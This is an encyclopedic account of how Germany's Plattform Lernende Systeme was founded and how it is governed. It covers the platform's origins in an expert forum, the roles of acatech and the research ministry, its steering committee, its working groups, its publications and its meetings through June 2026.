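# Plattform Lernende Systeme: how Germany's AI platform was founded and how acatech and the research ministry govern it

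## From an expert forum to the launch in 2017

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence, launched by the country's research ministry in 2017. Its members come from universities, companies and civil society, and they volunteer in working groups that write papers and recommendations on how Germany should develop and use AI. The research minister chairs the steering committee together with the president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. The managing office, which coordinates the work, is based at acatech. The platform uses "learning systems" to mean machines, robots and software that carry out abstractly described tasks by learning from data, without anyone programming each step.

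Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2025 progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* ("Shaping AI responsibly"), describes the platform as an independent broker. The claim is odd on its face, because a minister co-chairs the platform, but where the idea for the platform came from partly explains it. Nearly all accounts of that origin come from the platform, acatech and the government, which were themselves involved.

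### The academy and the ministry

Unlike the research ministry, acatech is not part of the government. It dates from 2002 and is based in Munich. It became a national academy in 2008, and the federal and state governments have funded it since then. It advises government and the public on technology, and its annual report for 2018 (acatech, 2019) describes that advice as independent, based on science and directed to the common good. It has two presidents at a time and, besides its scientific members, a senate with leading people from companies, trade unions, non-governmental organisations and research bodies. It also has unusually direct access to the top of government. When Henning Kagermann stepped down as president in May 2018, Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke at the ceremony and again entrusted the academy with preparing the government's regular "innovation dialogue" with business and science.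 acatech's leaders also had experience of running a national platform. According to a biographical note in a conference folder of the Deutscher Ethikrat (2017), the German Ethics Council, Kagermann chaired the steering committee of the National Platform for Electric Mobility from 2010.

In 2017 the research ministry was the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF), led by Johanna Wanka of the Christian Democrats. Since 2025 it has been the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR). By 2017 it had funded AI research for decades, but the amount is hard to determine because its statistics did not list AI separately. *Zur Forschungsförderung Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2018), by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reproduces ministry figures for projects in AI and data science: 78.1 million euros in 2009, a low of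 65.8 million in 2013 and 92.4 million in 2017. Until the autumn of 2017, most of the ministry's AI funding came through a general programme for information technology. Basic AI technologies got their own funding calls only from 2018, so the platform was launched just as the ministry was beginning to treat AI as a separate subject.

### The Expert Forum on Autonomous Systems

The idea for the platform took shape in the High-Tech Forum (Hightech-Forum), which from early 2015 advised the federal government on its High-Tech Strategy, the government's plan for research and innovation. The forum had 20 senior members from business, science and society. Its chairs were Reimund Neugebauer, president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large organisation for applied research, and Andreas Barner, president of the Stifterverband, an association of donors to science. The forum reported directly to the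 government, where Wanka took the lead. Eight expert forums did most of the detailed work, on subjects from digital health to small and medium-sized firms.

Kagermann led the expert forum on autonomous systems, which had six working groups. Four covered areas of application: production, road and rail transport, smart homes, and "hostile environments" such as the deep sea or nuclear plants under demolition. The fifth dealt with the underlying technology and the sixth with law and society. The group heads came from Siemens, Deutsche Bahn, the electrical firm Hager, Fraunhofer, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the consumer-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest.

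In April 2016 the forum published an interim report, the High-Tech Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016), and gave it to Wanka at the Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair. The experts wrote that Germany was strong in sensors, AI research and industrial robots, but that to stay competitive it had to act on machine learning and on collaboration between people and machines. They wanted closer ties between business and science in AI, and a "community platform" where companies with no experience of AI would work together with other groups of users. This was an early but faint precursor of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, which has a much larger role as a standing network of specialists that advises the whole country.

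The final report of the High-Tech Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, whose long version appeared in April 2017, defines a system as autonomous if it can reach a given goal by itself, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. Such a system perceives its surroundings through sensors, makes a plan and carries it out. The experts considered machine learning essential to this because nobody could program in advance a sensible reaction to every conceivable situation. This helps to explain why the project that followed took its name from learning rather than autonomy, since the ministry picked out the technology that the forum's cars, factories and robots had in common.

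The experts made eight general recommendations:

1. an early and lasting public dialogue about opportunities, limits and risks
2. a research programme on key technologies and on the social effects of autonomous systems
3. more expertise in machine learning, with public bodies and companies encouraged to release anonymised data for training
4. a roadmap for technical standards and a review of certification
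5. a legal framework that clears up licensing and liability, with time-limited "experimental clauses"
6. a thorough study of the effects on jobs and training
7. innovation labs and demonstration projects shared by science and industry
8. new rules for data protection and IT security

The experts asked the government to add autonomous systems to its *Zukunftsprojekte* ("forward-looking" or "strategic future" projects in the English texts), the themes around which it organises its research and innovation policy. They expected such a project to advance the eight points, which did not include a platform. They also admitted that no targeted, comparative studies of the market potential yet existed to support their case, and advised the government to commission one.

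acatech had a hand in both reports, though not quite the same one. It co-published the interim report with the forum and distributed it from its Munich address. Three of its staff, Susanne Kadner, Johannes Melzer and Johannes Winter, head the list of people who coordinated and edited it. For the final report the forum appears as sole publisher, but Kagermann is first among the seven authors, and Kadner and Winter again stand at the top of the coordinators, ahead of colleagues from DFKI, Siemens and elsewhere. The text carries a caveat that it gives the expert forum's opinion and not necessarily that of every member of the High-Tech Forum.

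Kagermann and Neugebauer handed a short version to Merkel and Wanka at CeBIT, the computer fair in Hanover, as the two toured it with the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe. The fair ran from 20 to 24 March 2017, according to acatech and DFKI's press notice *Zukunft der Robotik* (2017). Wanka immediately promised, as quoted in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*, that the ministry would study the recommendations, launch a platform and "shortly" set up a forward-looking project. The platform was therefore public policy about two months before its formal announcement.

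### The model: Industrie 4.0

Wanka had a precedent in Germany's platform for Industrie 4.0, the German name for networked manufacturing in which machines, products and suppliers exchange data. That project had also begun with recommendations, which a working group and acatech published in 2013. A similar report on internet-based services, *Smart Service Welt*, followed in 2015. In its report for 2018, acatech said it had largely initiated both projects. The academy's name on the two founding reports gives this claim some support.

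Learning systems followed the same path as Industrie 4.0. Experts working with acatech wrote recommendations, the government made the theme a forward-looking project, and a platform then brought research and business together around it. At the launch, the ministry presented the new body as a second platform beside the existing one, on another important issue of the digital transformation. The two platforms also had people in common, including Kagermann, who became global representative and adviser of Plattform Industrie 4.0 in the same year.

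The subject, however, was much wider than that of Industrie 4.0, which is fundamentally about factories. Learning systems are used in hospitals, cars, offices and police work, and they raise legal and ethical questions that a manufacturing programme could mostly leave to others.

### From the announcement to the working groups

The formal announcement came in mid-May 2017. *Autonomes Fahren* (2017), a report of 16 May on the motoring news site Auto-Medienportal.Net, says the ministry was starting a project called "Learning Systems", with a platform of experts as its first step. The platform was to improve cooperation between research and application. The ministry saw particular uses in services, automated vehicles, robots for hostile environments and IT security. That month the High-Tech Forum also concluded its work with joint recommendations from all eight expert forums (Hightech-Forum,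 2017).

Wanka's first reason was that AI could improve people's lives if they used it properly, which required them to know what learning systems could do and where their weaknesses lay. Her second was that Germany was in an excellent position in machine learning and had the world's largest AI institute by revenue and research staff, DFKI. According to the report, German companies also held almost 70 per cent of the world's patents on autonomous vehicles (1,596 out of 2,309).

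The patent figure warrants some caution, because it evidently depends on what one counts. In their final report, the forum's experts had put the German share of patent applications for autonomous driving since 2010 at 58 per cent. Either number is better evidence of a strong car industry than of strength in machine learning, which the new project was named after.

The steering committee must have met between the announcement in May and the start of work in October. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*, an undated notice reporting the ministry's plan and the committee's decisions, places the meeting only on the previous day, but it refers to the announcement as past and the start of work as still to come. The committee already had five members, including Wanka and Dieter Spath, who was by then acatech's other president. Five more were appointed at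 the meeting, most of them heads of large companies.

By now Wanka was arguing more in terms of economic return. She said it was time for Germany to benefit more from AI, that its research was excellent by international standards, and that changes as far-reaching as those of Industrie 4.0 were coming. The project, she said, was meant to pool the country's forces. Spath wanted Germany to be a leading provider and user of learning systems, and promised an open debate on the legal, ethical and social questions. The forum's recommendations had already combined promotion of the technology with open debate. Public dialogue came first in them, but one of its stated purposes was to win acceptance for autonomous systems.

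Seven working groups were to begin in October 2017, with experts from industry, science and society. The exact day is not on record, but they seem to have started on schedule. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Designing AI* describes how the heads of all seven presented their topics in Berlin on 8 January 2018. The platform said that it also wanted to link up with Plattform Industrie 4.0. The academy's annual report for 2018 dates the start of the platform's work to that year. This is consistent with a founding in 2017, since 2018 brought the first publications, a map of AI applications in Germany and scenarios for cancer medicine and rescue missions.

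### Who proposed the platform

Who gets credit for the idea has changed over time. In 2017 it was the Expert Forum. The May report calls the project a result of the forum's work, and the launch notice describes the platform as a follow-up to that work and does not present acatech as a proposer.

From 2018, accounts of the platform's founding named two proposers. In a flyer from about that year, Plattform Lernende Systeme stated that the ministry had initiated it at the suggestion of both the Expert Forum and acatech. The same statement appears in its May 2019 press release, *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, and its 2020 progress report, *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society*. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, repeated it in December 2018 but cited the platform's own website, so this isn't independent confirmation.

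The 2025 progress report no longer mentions the forum. It states that the ministry founded the platform at acatech's suggestion, and an undated page on the platform's website, *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives*, gives the same account. Nobody seems to have explained the change. The forum may have been left out just to shorten the account, since the High-Tech Forum of those years had ended long before and few readers in 2025 would have known what it was.

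The shorter version distorts little, because the two proposers were hardly separate at the top. Kagermann was both the forum's spokesman and acatech's president. He was still president when the platform started, and he and Spath signed the academy's annual report for 2016, dated May 2017 (acatech, 2017). The academy's staff ran the forum's editorial work, and one of them, Johannes Winter, appears in the photograph published with the launch notice. Claudia Eckert, who co-chairs the platform today as acatech's president, was one of the forum's experts when she was a researcher at Fraunhofer.

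Below that level, the forum extended well beyond acatech. More than 60 experts contributed, including people from the trade union federation DGB and the federation of consumer organisations. The final report lists only one of them, Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg, with an acatech affiliation, although others may also have belonged to the academy. Crediting acatech alone is therefore incomplete rather than false, because unions, consumer advocates and companies also contributed to the advice.

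It also leaves out the ministry's own role. The final report lists three research ministry officials, Wolf-Dieter Lukas, Ramona Korte and Ute Bernhardt, as government participants, alongside three from the economics ministry. None of them is among the seven authors, but Lukas and Bernhardt also appear in the launch photograph. It is hard to see the platform as something outsiders suggested to the ministry, because the suggestion came from a forum in which the ministry's own officials had taken part all along.

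## The mandate and the bodies that carry it out

On 18 April 2018, when the working groups had existed for half a year, the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme affirmed a mission statement of about a page, *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform* ("The platform's self-conception and aims"). It was the first full account of the platform's purpose and is the closest thing the platform has to a charter. Much of it was familiar, because the platform had already described itself in January as an "independent broker" that would promote public debate, encourage joint research and make Germany a leading supplier of the technology.

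### What the platform is for

The committee defined learning systems as systems that get their abilities from data, whereas the Expert Forum had defined autonomous systems by their independence from human control. A program that reads X-ray images for a doctor is a learning system under the committee's definition, but it would hardly have counted as autonomous, because the doctor still decides. The new definition widened the subject from cars and robots to most of what people now call AI.

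The mission statement has seven aims:

1. shape learning systems so that people can live together well, fairly and responsibly
2. strengthen the skills that people need to develop and use such systems
3. bring different perspectives together as an independent broker
4. promote public dialogue on AI
5. develop goals and scenarios for the use of learning systems
6. encourage cooperation in research and development
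7. position Germany as a leading supplier of the technology

The English version, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Mission statement*, changes the broker to an "independent intermediary" and Germany to "the leading supplier". The second change is probably a translation error, as the platform's other English texts use "a leading supplier". On its website, the platform adds good working practices and sustainable growth to the goals, and wants to turn German know-how into marketable applications. The list in the 2020 progress report omits the seventh aim, but the platform still promises in the accompanying text to make Germany a technology leader, so little seems to have changed.

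The platform pursues all this through advice. Its experts discuss opportunities and problems, and turn their discussions into scenarios, recommendations, design options or roadmaps. They cannot make rules or hand out research money. For instance, two of the groups have written about how AI systems could be certified, but other bodies would have to certify them.

Any influence the platform has therefore depends on people with such powers, and it has good access to them. In October 2018, shortly before the government adopted its AI strategy, the steering committee discussed it with Anja Karliczek, who had succeeded Wanka as research minister. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the committee advised on the strategy's content and proposed ways to develop it further, because the platform was helping to carry it out.

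### Where the aims could pull apart

The committee did not rank the seven aims, and two of its members stressed different ones when Plattform Lernende Systeme announced the mission statement. Elmar Degenhart, head of the car supplier Continental, wanted Germany and Europe to take the lead to keep their competitive position, quality of life and jobs. Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen who had joined the committee by then, said that the autonomy of machines should always come second to control and human welfare. Their views are partly compatible, since Degenhart also asked for responsible use, but putting market leadership or control first could lead to different decisions about whether to sell a product.

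The public debate raises the same problem. If its purpose is to find out what people want, they must be free to reject AI, but an industry that hopes to lead the market needs them to accept it. People in the platform have described the purpose both ways. Tanja Rückert, a Bosch manager on the steering committee, said in the 2020 progress report that the platform could do much for the acceptance of AI, and that its publications and map of AI applications created trust. In the platform's press release *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (November 2020), acatech's president Karl-Heinz Streibich wanted people to understand AI well enough to accept it, help shape it or make an informed decision to reject it, but he also called this understanding a precondition for public acceptance.

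Katharina Morik, a computer scientist who co-led one of the working groups, wrote in the 2020 progress report that trustworthy, people-oriented AI research could become a competitive advantage for Europe. This may be right where customers notice the difference and pay for it, but it is less convincing where a company has to pay for a safeguard that customers never see, such as an outside inspection of its software. The steering committee faced this difficulty in a November 2020 position paper. It saw certification as a way to make AI trustworthy, but warned against over-regulation in case certification held back innovation.

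### The steering committee

The steering committee (Lenkungskreis) had ten members at the launch. Johanna Wanka chaired it for the ministry and Dieter Spath for acatech. Three members headed research institutions: Reimund Neugebauer of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI and Holger Hanselka of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The other five came from companies. Degenhart, Reinhard Ploss of the chip maker Infineon and Frank Riemensperger of the consultancy Accenture ran large firms, while Ralf Klinkenberg of RapidMiner and Hanna Köpcke of Webdata Solutions had founded or co-founded small ones.

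Companies thus held half of the seats, and nobody came from a trade union, a consumer group or a charity. Ammicht Quinn, who brought in ethics, was an academic. This makeup was intended, as the platform's flyer *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Wohl der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2018) describes the committee as consisting of "personalities from science and business".

The research ministry appoints the members. In 2018 the platform reported that the ministry had appointed those from business and science to represent important topics, disciplines, sectors and company sizes. By November 2020 it reported that the ministry appointed all members. For people from business, the employer seems to matter as much as the person. When Rückert moved from SAP to Bosch in 2018, she stayed on the committee as Bosch's representative, and Bernd Leukert of SAP's management board took her old place.

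acatech, in acatech's *Lernende Systeme*, an undated page on its website, describes the committee's job as setting the platform's strategic direction and deciding which issues it addresses. The committee does this in about two meetings a year. It held its fourth in October 2018 and its seventh in May 2020, when, according to acatech's *Strengthening the resilience of our economy and society* (2020), it discussed AI in the pandemic and the platform's current priorities. The seventeenth followed in June 2026. A typical decision came out of the October 2018 meeting, where the members agreed to take the debate on AI to a wider public. The platform planned to do so at the government's Digital Summit that December, with scenarios of how AI might support people in the near future.

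Research minister Dorothee Bär and acatech president Claudia Eckert co-chair the platform. When Plattform Lernende Systeme announced them as co-chairs, it gave both the same task of guiding the network's strategy and content. The co-chairs' relative rank was less clear at the start, when the launch notice called Spath "Vice-Chairman" in one place and named him as chair alongside Wanka in another. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026) reported that Eckert chaired the June 2026 meeting and that Bär took part in the discussion. None of these accounts mentions a voting rule or what happens if the two disagree.

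### The working groups

The seven working groups are the core of the platform, and their members do most of the writing. Four of the original groups dealt with themes that affect every use of learning systems, and three with particular fields of application. Their heads presented these first topics in January 2018:

| Group | Heads | First topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-cutting themes** | | |
| 1. Technological Enablers and Data Science | Katharina Morik, Volker Markl | strengths and weaknesses of German AI research, training |
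| 2. Future of Work and Human-Machine Interaction | Elisabeth André, Wilhelm Bauer | changes in working life, "good" cooperation between people and machines |
| 3. IT Security, Privacy, Legal and Ethical Framework | Jörn Müller-Quade, Eric Hilgendorf | liability, data protection, non-discrimination, IT security |
| 4. Business Model Innovations | Susanne Boll-Westermann, Uwe Riss | new business models and customer relations |
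| **Fields of application** | | |
| 5. Mobility and Intelligent Transport Systems | Christoph Peylo, Tobias Hesse | better connected, safer and more comfortable transport |
| 6. Health Care, Medical Technology, Care | Klemens Budde | patient data, digital assistance, public acceptance |
| 7. Hostile-to-Life Environments | Jürgen Beyerer, Frank Kirchner | systems for extreme conditions |

The platform's working groups partly follow those of the Expert Forum. Transport, hostile environments, technology and law had groups in both. The platform dropped the forum's groups on production and smart homes, the former perhaps because Plattform Industrie 4.0 already dealt with factories. It added separate groups on work, business models and health.

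Researchers are much better represented among the group heads than on the steering committee. By the end of 2020 each group had two heads, and 11 of the 14 worked at universities, research institutes or, in Budde's case, the Charité hospital in Berlin. The other three came from Bosch, the medical technology firm Dräger and a company called ValueWorks. It is unclear who chooses the ordinary members. L3S, a research centre in Hanover, later announced that two of its scientists had been appointed to the groups on technology and health, but did not say who had appointed them.

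Civil society takes part in the platform through its working groups. The 2020 progress report lists people from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, the service union ver.di and the union federation DGB in the group on work. The DGB also had a member in the group on law and ethics, and ver.di and the chemical workers' union IG BCE each had one in the group on business models. The health group included Hannelore Loskill of the self-help federation BAG Selbsthilfe, Hardy Müller of a patient safety alliance and Eva Maria Welskop-Deffaa of the Catholic charity Caritas.

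In total, nine of the roughly 150 people named came from unions, patient groups and charities. They were in groups where their organisations had an obvious stake, and the unions could speak there for employees whom the steering committee did not represent. The groups on technology, mobility and hostile environments had no such members, although passengers and residents have an interest in how automated traffic develops. The hostile environments group included practitioners, among them one from a fire service institute and one from a firm that sends robots into nuclear accidents.

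The same list ends with 13 people who "support" the working groups, one for each committee member other than the minister. Almost all of them work for the member's own organisation, such as Continental, SAP, Fraunhofer or acatech, and Köpcke fills the role herself. Their duties are not public, but they presumably keep the committee members informed and pass suggestions between the committee and the groups. That would fit the promise at the launch that the two levels would work in "close coordination".

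### The managing office

Because the members have other jobs, the platform depends heavily on its managing office (Geschäftsstelle), which has addresses in Munich and Berlin. The office's staff coordinate the groups, organise events and answer questions from companies, politicians and the media. At the end of 2020, 11 people shared the equivalent of seven full-time posts there. Most were scientific officers or worked on press and publications.

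Johannes Winter, who had helped coordinate both of the Expert Forum's reports, was its head. Johannes Melzer, another coordinator of the interim report, also worked there. The academy's staff therefore did much the same work as before the launch, organising outside experts and editing their texts. They could also write for the platform themselves, as they did with the 2020 progress report.

### From a topic to a published paper

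*Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung* ("Artificial intelligence and discrimination"), a white paper from June 2019, is an early example of how this works. The topic came from the third working group, whose heads had named non-discrimination as a priority in January 2018, before the committee affirmed the mission statement. The group's law and ethics subgroup, one of two, took on the paper. Susanne Beck of Leibniz University Hannover wrote it with Armin Grunwald of KIT, Tobias Matzner of Paderborn University and Kai Jacob of SAP. They last checked their online sources on 28 March 2019, so the text was probably nearly finished by then. Melzer and Stephanie Dachsberger, a colleague at the managing office, edited it.

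The four authors define discrimination as treating like cases differently, or different cases alike, without justification. One of their examples is a company's recruiting software that marked down women because it had learned from ten years of mostly male hires. They argue that deleting sex or ethnicity from the data is not enough, because a person's address or finances can stand in for it.

Nor can programmers simply make fairness the goal. The authors cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues on three conditions that a fair risk score should meet:

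- If the score gives a group of people a 10 per cent risk, a tenth of them should turn out to have the trait in question.
- People who do have the trait should get the same average score in every group, for example among men and among women.
- People who do not have it should also get the same average score in every group.

Each condition seems reasonable, but in general no score can satisfy all three perfectly. Somebody has to choose between them, and that choice is as much political as technical.

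The authors weigh the platform's social aims against its industrial ones. They consider an independent body that would check the results of learning systems on behalf of citizens, and they want manufacturers or operators to monitor their systems in use and pay for damage from discrimination. But they also write that transparency is not an end in itself, because company secrets matter for technological progress, and they warn against over-regulation. Beck's *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, the English summary, includes both sides of the argument. There is no record of who wrote which part, so the caveats cannot be traced to the author from SAP.

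The cover lists Beck "et al." and the working group. The platform is the publisher, at the managing office's address. The paper credits authors and editors but nobody who approved it. The steering committee or the ministry may have seen a draft, but the committee can hardly have gone through every text line by line, since it met about twice a year and the working groups published more than a dozen papers and scenarios in 2019. At the platform's annual conference that year, the heads of the working groups ceremonially handed the new publications to the co-chairs.

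acatech then made the paper sound firmer than it was. In its notice on Beck's *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, members of the platform are "calling" for an independent monitoring body, which the authors had only described as conceivable. At least the notice attributed the demand to members and not to the platform as a whole.

Other papers are credited differently. The committee's own members wrote the position paper of November 2020. *Vernetzen, bewegen, transportieren* ("Connecting, moving, transporting"), also from June 2019, appeared in the name of the entire mobility group, whose members came from science and business, according to the press release (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2019). The group recommended a shared data platform for all kinds of transport and made the design of that platform its next project, so it evidently had some freedom to set its agenda.

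The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where Hesse worked, catalogued the same report under Hesse, Peylo and colleagues (2019), *Auf dem Weg zu einem intelligenten Mobilitätsraum*. Its record lists 23 authors. Three of them are members of the managing office, and the report itself credits two of those three only as editors. The record gives the publisher as "BMBF Plattform Lernende Systeme", putting the ministry's initials before the platform's name.

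## Leadership, membership and work from 2018 to 2026

Since 2017, five research ministers from four parties have held one of the two chairs of the platform's steering committee, and five acatech presidents have held the other. When Plattform Lernende Systeme announced its current leaders in 2025, it said that the minister and the president hold these chairs by virtue of their offices. The platform's leadership therefore changes when an election brings in a new minister or when acatech gets a new president.

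### The co-chairs

| Period | Research minister | acatech co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to March 2018 | Johanna Wanka (CDU) | Dieter Spath |
| March 2018 to about autumn 2018 | Anja Karliczek (CDU) | Dieter Spath |
| about autumn 2018 to December 2021 | Anja Karliczek | Karl-Heinz Streibich |
| December 2021 to March 2022 | Bettina Stark-Watzinger (FDP) | Karl-Heinz Streibich |
| March 2022 to about early 2023 | Bettina Stark-Watzinger | Reinhard Ploss |
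| about early 2023 to November 2024 | Bettina Stark-Watzinger | Jan Wörner |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Cem Özdemir (Greens) | Jan Wörner |
| May and June 2025 | Dorothee Bär (CSU) | Jan Wörner |
| since 1 July 2025 | Dorothee Bär | Claudia Eckert |

Özdemir's row is inferred from the rule that the research minister holds the chair. When the governing coalition broke up in November 2024, Stark-Watzinger left office and Özdemir, the agriculture minister, took on the research ministry as well. The platform's announcement omits his six months in that post and presents Bär as Stark-Watzinger's successor. Since the committee meets only about twice a year, Özdemir may never have chaired a meeting.

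On the academy's side, the chair has alternated between science and business. acatech has one president from each field, as acatech (2026) explained when Siegfried Russwurm took over the industry post that April. Spath, an engineer and head of a Fraunhofer institute, became president on 8 February 2017, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Dieter Spath is new acatech president* (2017). Streibich, the outgoing head of Software AG, succeeded Henning Kagermann as acatech president in May 2018 and soon replaced Spath at the platform. Spath remained president of the academy until March 2021. Plattform Lernende Systeme's undated notice *Change to joint leadership* attributes the switch to the "division of responsibilities" between the two presidents, with Streibich as the business expert.

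Ploss, who came next, was also from business and had been on the steering committee since 2017 as head of Infineon. After him the chair returned to the science side, first to Wörner, a former head of the European Space Agency, then to Eckert. Neither of the industry presidents since Ploss, Thomas Weber and Russwurm, has co-chaired the platform, and there seems to be no public explanation for the change.

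acatech's co-chair has nearly always been one of its sitting presidents. The exception is Ploss, who gave up the presidency for family reasons on 13 December 2022, as acatech (2022) reported. Four weeks later, a press release on the state of AI research, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Germany* (2023), still quoted him as co-chair. Perhaps the platform had no successor yet, or had simply prepared the text before he left. An older page by acatech names the co-chairs as Karliczek and "former" president Streibich, but Karliczek left office before Streibich did, so the page probably just mixes information from different years.

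Eckert also came from within the platform, where she had been in the working group on security, law and ethics since 2017. She is a computer scientist and runs AISEC, the Fraunhofer institute for IT security. Bär was the government's commissioner for digitalisation until 2021 but, like the other ministers, had no earlier role in the platform.

### The ministry's new remit

In May 2025, the new government under Friedrich Merz renamed the research ministry, moved most of its education policy to the family ministry, and gave it responsibility for spaceflight, which had belonged to the economics ministry. The platform stayed with the research ministry, which still appoints the steering committee. However, the platform also aims to strengthen people's AI skills, and the family minister, who is now responsible for much of that work, has no seat on the committee.

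Each co-chair wrote a foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2025 progress report. Bär wants Germany to become a top technology country again, and she gives the platform the "complex permanent task" of assessing AI developments ethically and questioning them where necessary. Eckert recommends that Germany invest above all in AI for particular fields, where it can build on existing strengths, and suggests trustworthy AI as a technological focus. Both want Germany to be competitive and technologically sovereign, meaning less dependent on other countries.

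### The steering committee since 2017

The latest available list, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Steering committee* as of January 2026, has 13 people, three more than in 2017. Five of the original ten are still members: Wolfgang Wahlster, Holger Hanselka, Ralf Klinkenberg, Hanna Köpcke and Frank Riemensperger. Hanselka has since moved from KIT to Fraunhofer and now holds Fraunhofer's seat. KIT no longer has a seat.

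Companies tend to keep their seats when their representatives leave. Elke Reichart succeeded Ploss as Infineon's representative, Philipp Herzig now represents SAP, and Martin Böhm has replaced Hans Dietl for Ottobock, which makes prostheses. Tanja Rückert still represents Bosch. Jaroslaw Kutylowski of DeepL, a Cologne company that builds its own language models for translation, joined more recently.

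Riemensperger kept his seat after leaving Accenture. He had left by March 2022, when he joined acatech's executive board, and the platform now lists him with no employer. Continental seems to have dropped out. The 2025 progress report lists Nino Romano as its representative, but he is missing from the January list. This may be because Continental had, in between, spun off its car electronics business as a separate company, Aumovio.

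Seven of the 13 members now represent companies, or eight counting Riemensperger, compared with five of ten in 2017. The committee still has no one from a trade union, a consumer group or a patient organisation. Small companies are also less represented, because larger software companies have since bought Klinkenberg's and Köpcke's firms.

### From hostile environments to learning robots

The platform still has seven working groups. Several of them got new heads around the platform's fifth anniversary in September 2022, including Volker Tresp of LMU Munich in the technology group, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's notice *Platform Lernende Systeme* (2022). Six of the 13 heads who presented the first topics in January 2018 were still in their posts in 2025.

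The seventh group changed most, widening its focus from hostile environments to learning robots in any setting. It took its new name after 2020. Jürgen Beyerer has led the group throughout, and according to DFKI, Elsa Kirchner became co-head in September 2022. The group still covers space and underwater robots, but also robots for nursing, farming, recycling and the skilled trades. The wider scope makes sense because robots that can learn new tasks are useful in many places, most of which are not dangerous.

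The third group has split into two, one for each of its subgroups. Jörn Müller-Quade of KIT and Detlef Houdeau of Infineon now lead IT security and privacy, and Frauke Rostalski of the University of Cologne and Jessica Heesen of the University of Tübingen lead law and ethics. In smaller changes, the group on work added training to its title, and the group on business models added innovation and business processes.

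After the split there are 16 heads, four of them from companies, about the same share as in 2020. Unions are still represented in the group on work, which also has a member from the employers' federation BDA. The managing office has grown from 11 people to 14, and Thomas Schmidt has replaced Johannes Winter as its head.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, has changed what the groups write about more than any reorganisation has. By 2024 they were writing about deepfakes in elections, the use of AI in courts and the European Union's AI Act. The 2025 progress report lists 14 publications from March 2024 to September 2025, ten of them white papers. The platform also updates its map of AI in Germany, which showed 1,260 applications and 733 degree programmes in September 2025.

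### The 2020 position paper

The steering committee seldom writes anything itself, but it did after the pandemic began. At its seventh meeting, held online in May 2020, members discussed programs that recognised COVID-19 pneumonia in scans within seconds, simulations of contact restrictions, and chatbots that answered the public's questions. They agreed to write a paper for the general public on how AI and digitisation could make society more resilient, for example through better health care or simpler public services.

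The committee published it on 16 November 2020 as *Zukunftsfähigkeit mit KI sichern* ("Securing future viability with AI"). The members argued that AI strengthens an economy's resilience and digital sovereignty, and so its competitiveness. For instance, AI can monitor machines remotely or reorganise a supply chain when a delivery fails. They also said that AI had fallen short in the pandemic, mainly where suitable training data or fast enough data connections were missing.

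Plattform Lernende Systeme summarised their remedies as open European data spaces where organisations can exchange data securely, independent cloud services spread over many sites, and networks in which companies develop new business models from shared data. Staff in hospitals, public offices and companies would also need to learn how to assess and check AI systems. The emphasis had moved somewhat since May, from what AI could do for patients and citizens to what the economy needed to use it, as might be expected of a committee with so many company managers.

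At the May meeting, the Steering Committee also discussed the working groups' results on the priority topics for 2020, including a booklet of examples of how companies create value from data. According to acatech, the booklet was to appear shortly "with further suggestions from the Steering Committee", so the committee had some influence on the content of at least one publication before it came out.

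### The 16th meeting and the Hightech Agenda

By the 16th meeting, the committee was mainly discussing government policy. Plattform Lernende Systeme's notice of the meeting is undated, but Eckert chaired the meeting, so it took place between July 2025 and June 2026. Bär attended to discuss the Hightech Agenda, the government's plan to promote six key technologies by 2030. The plan for AI included more computing capacity, at least one "AI gigafactory" (a very large data centre for training AI models), support for robotics and medicine, and a roadmap to identify gaps.

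The members wanted clear, measurable targets and coordination across ministries. They also recommended the platform itself as a mediator because it combines technical knowledge with ethics, law and social science. They wanted the agenda to make more use of this expertise on questions such as liability and public acceptance. The advice was sensible, but following it would also give the platform more work.

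Björn Heismann of Siemens Healthineers spoke about medical devices that use AI, which have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The two laws overlap but don't fit together properly, and Heismann argued that this double regulation hits small and medium-sized firms hardest. The platform's health group, of which he is a member, had published a paper on the same problem in September 2025. The committee agreed that regulation and innovation needed "rebalancing". Heismann's employer is a large manufacturer with an interest in simpler rules, but the difficulty for small firms may still be real.

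Heesen gave the other talk, on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. She pointed out that the term has no agreed definition and that experts disagree on whether such AI is possible and whether today's systems are already leading to it. But questions about liability and the power of large technology companies need answers now. The members agreed that "speculative narratives about superintelligence" should not distract from actual developments in the technology.

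### The 17th meeting, June 2026

The committee's agenda for its meeting in Berlin on 22 June 2026 included some of those developments. The government now had its AI roadmap, with 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures. By 2030, AI is to generate ten per cent of Germany's economic output and the country to become a leading provider of industrial AI and robotics. The main projects are the gigafactory, internationally successful AI systems for particular fields, and better technical infrastructure.

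The members had asked for something like these milestones at the previous meeting, but the government was already planning a roadmap by then. The ten per cent target was older still. The platform's accounts of the two meetings do not define AI-generated output, so a car designed with the help of AI could count towards the target in full, in part or not at all.

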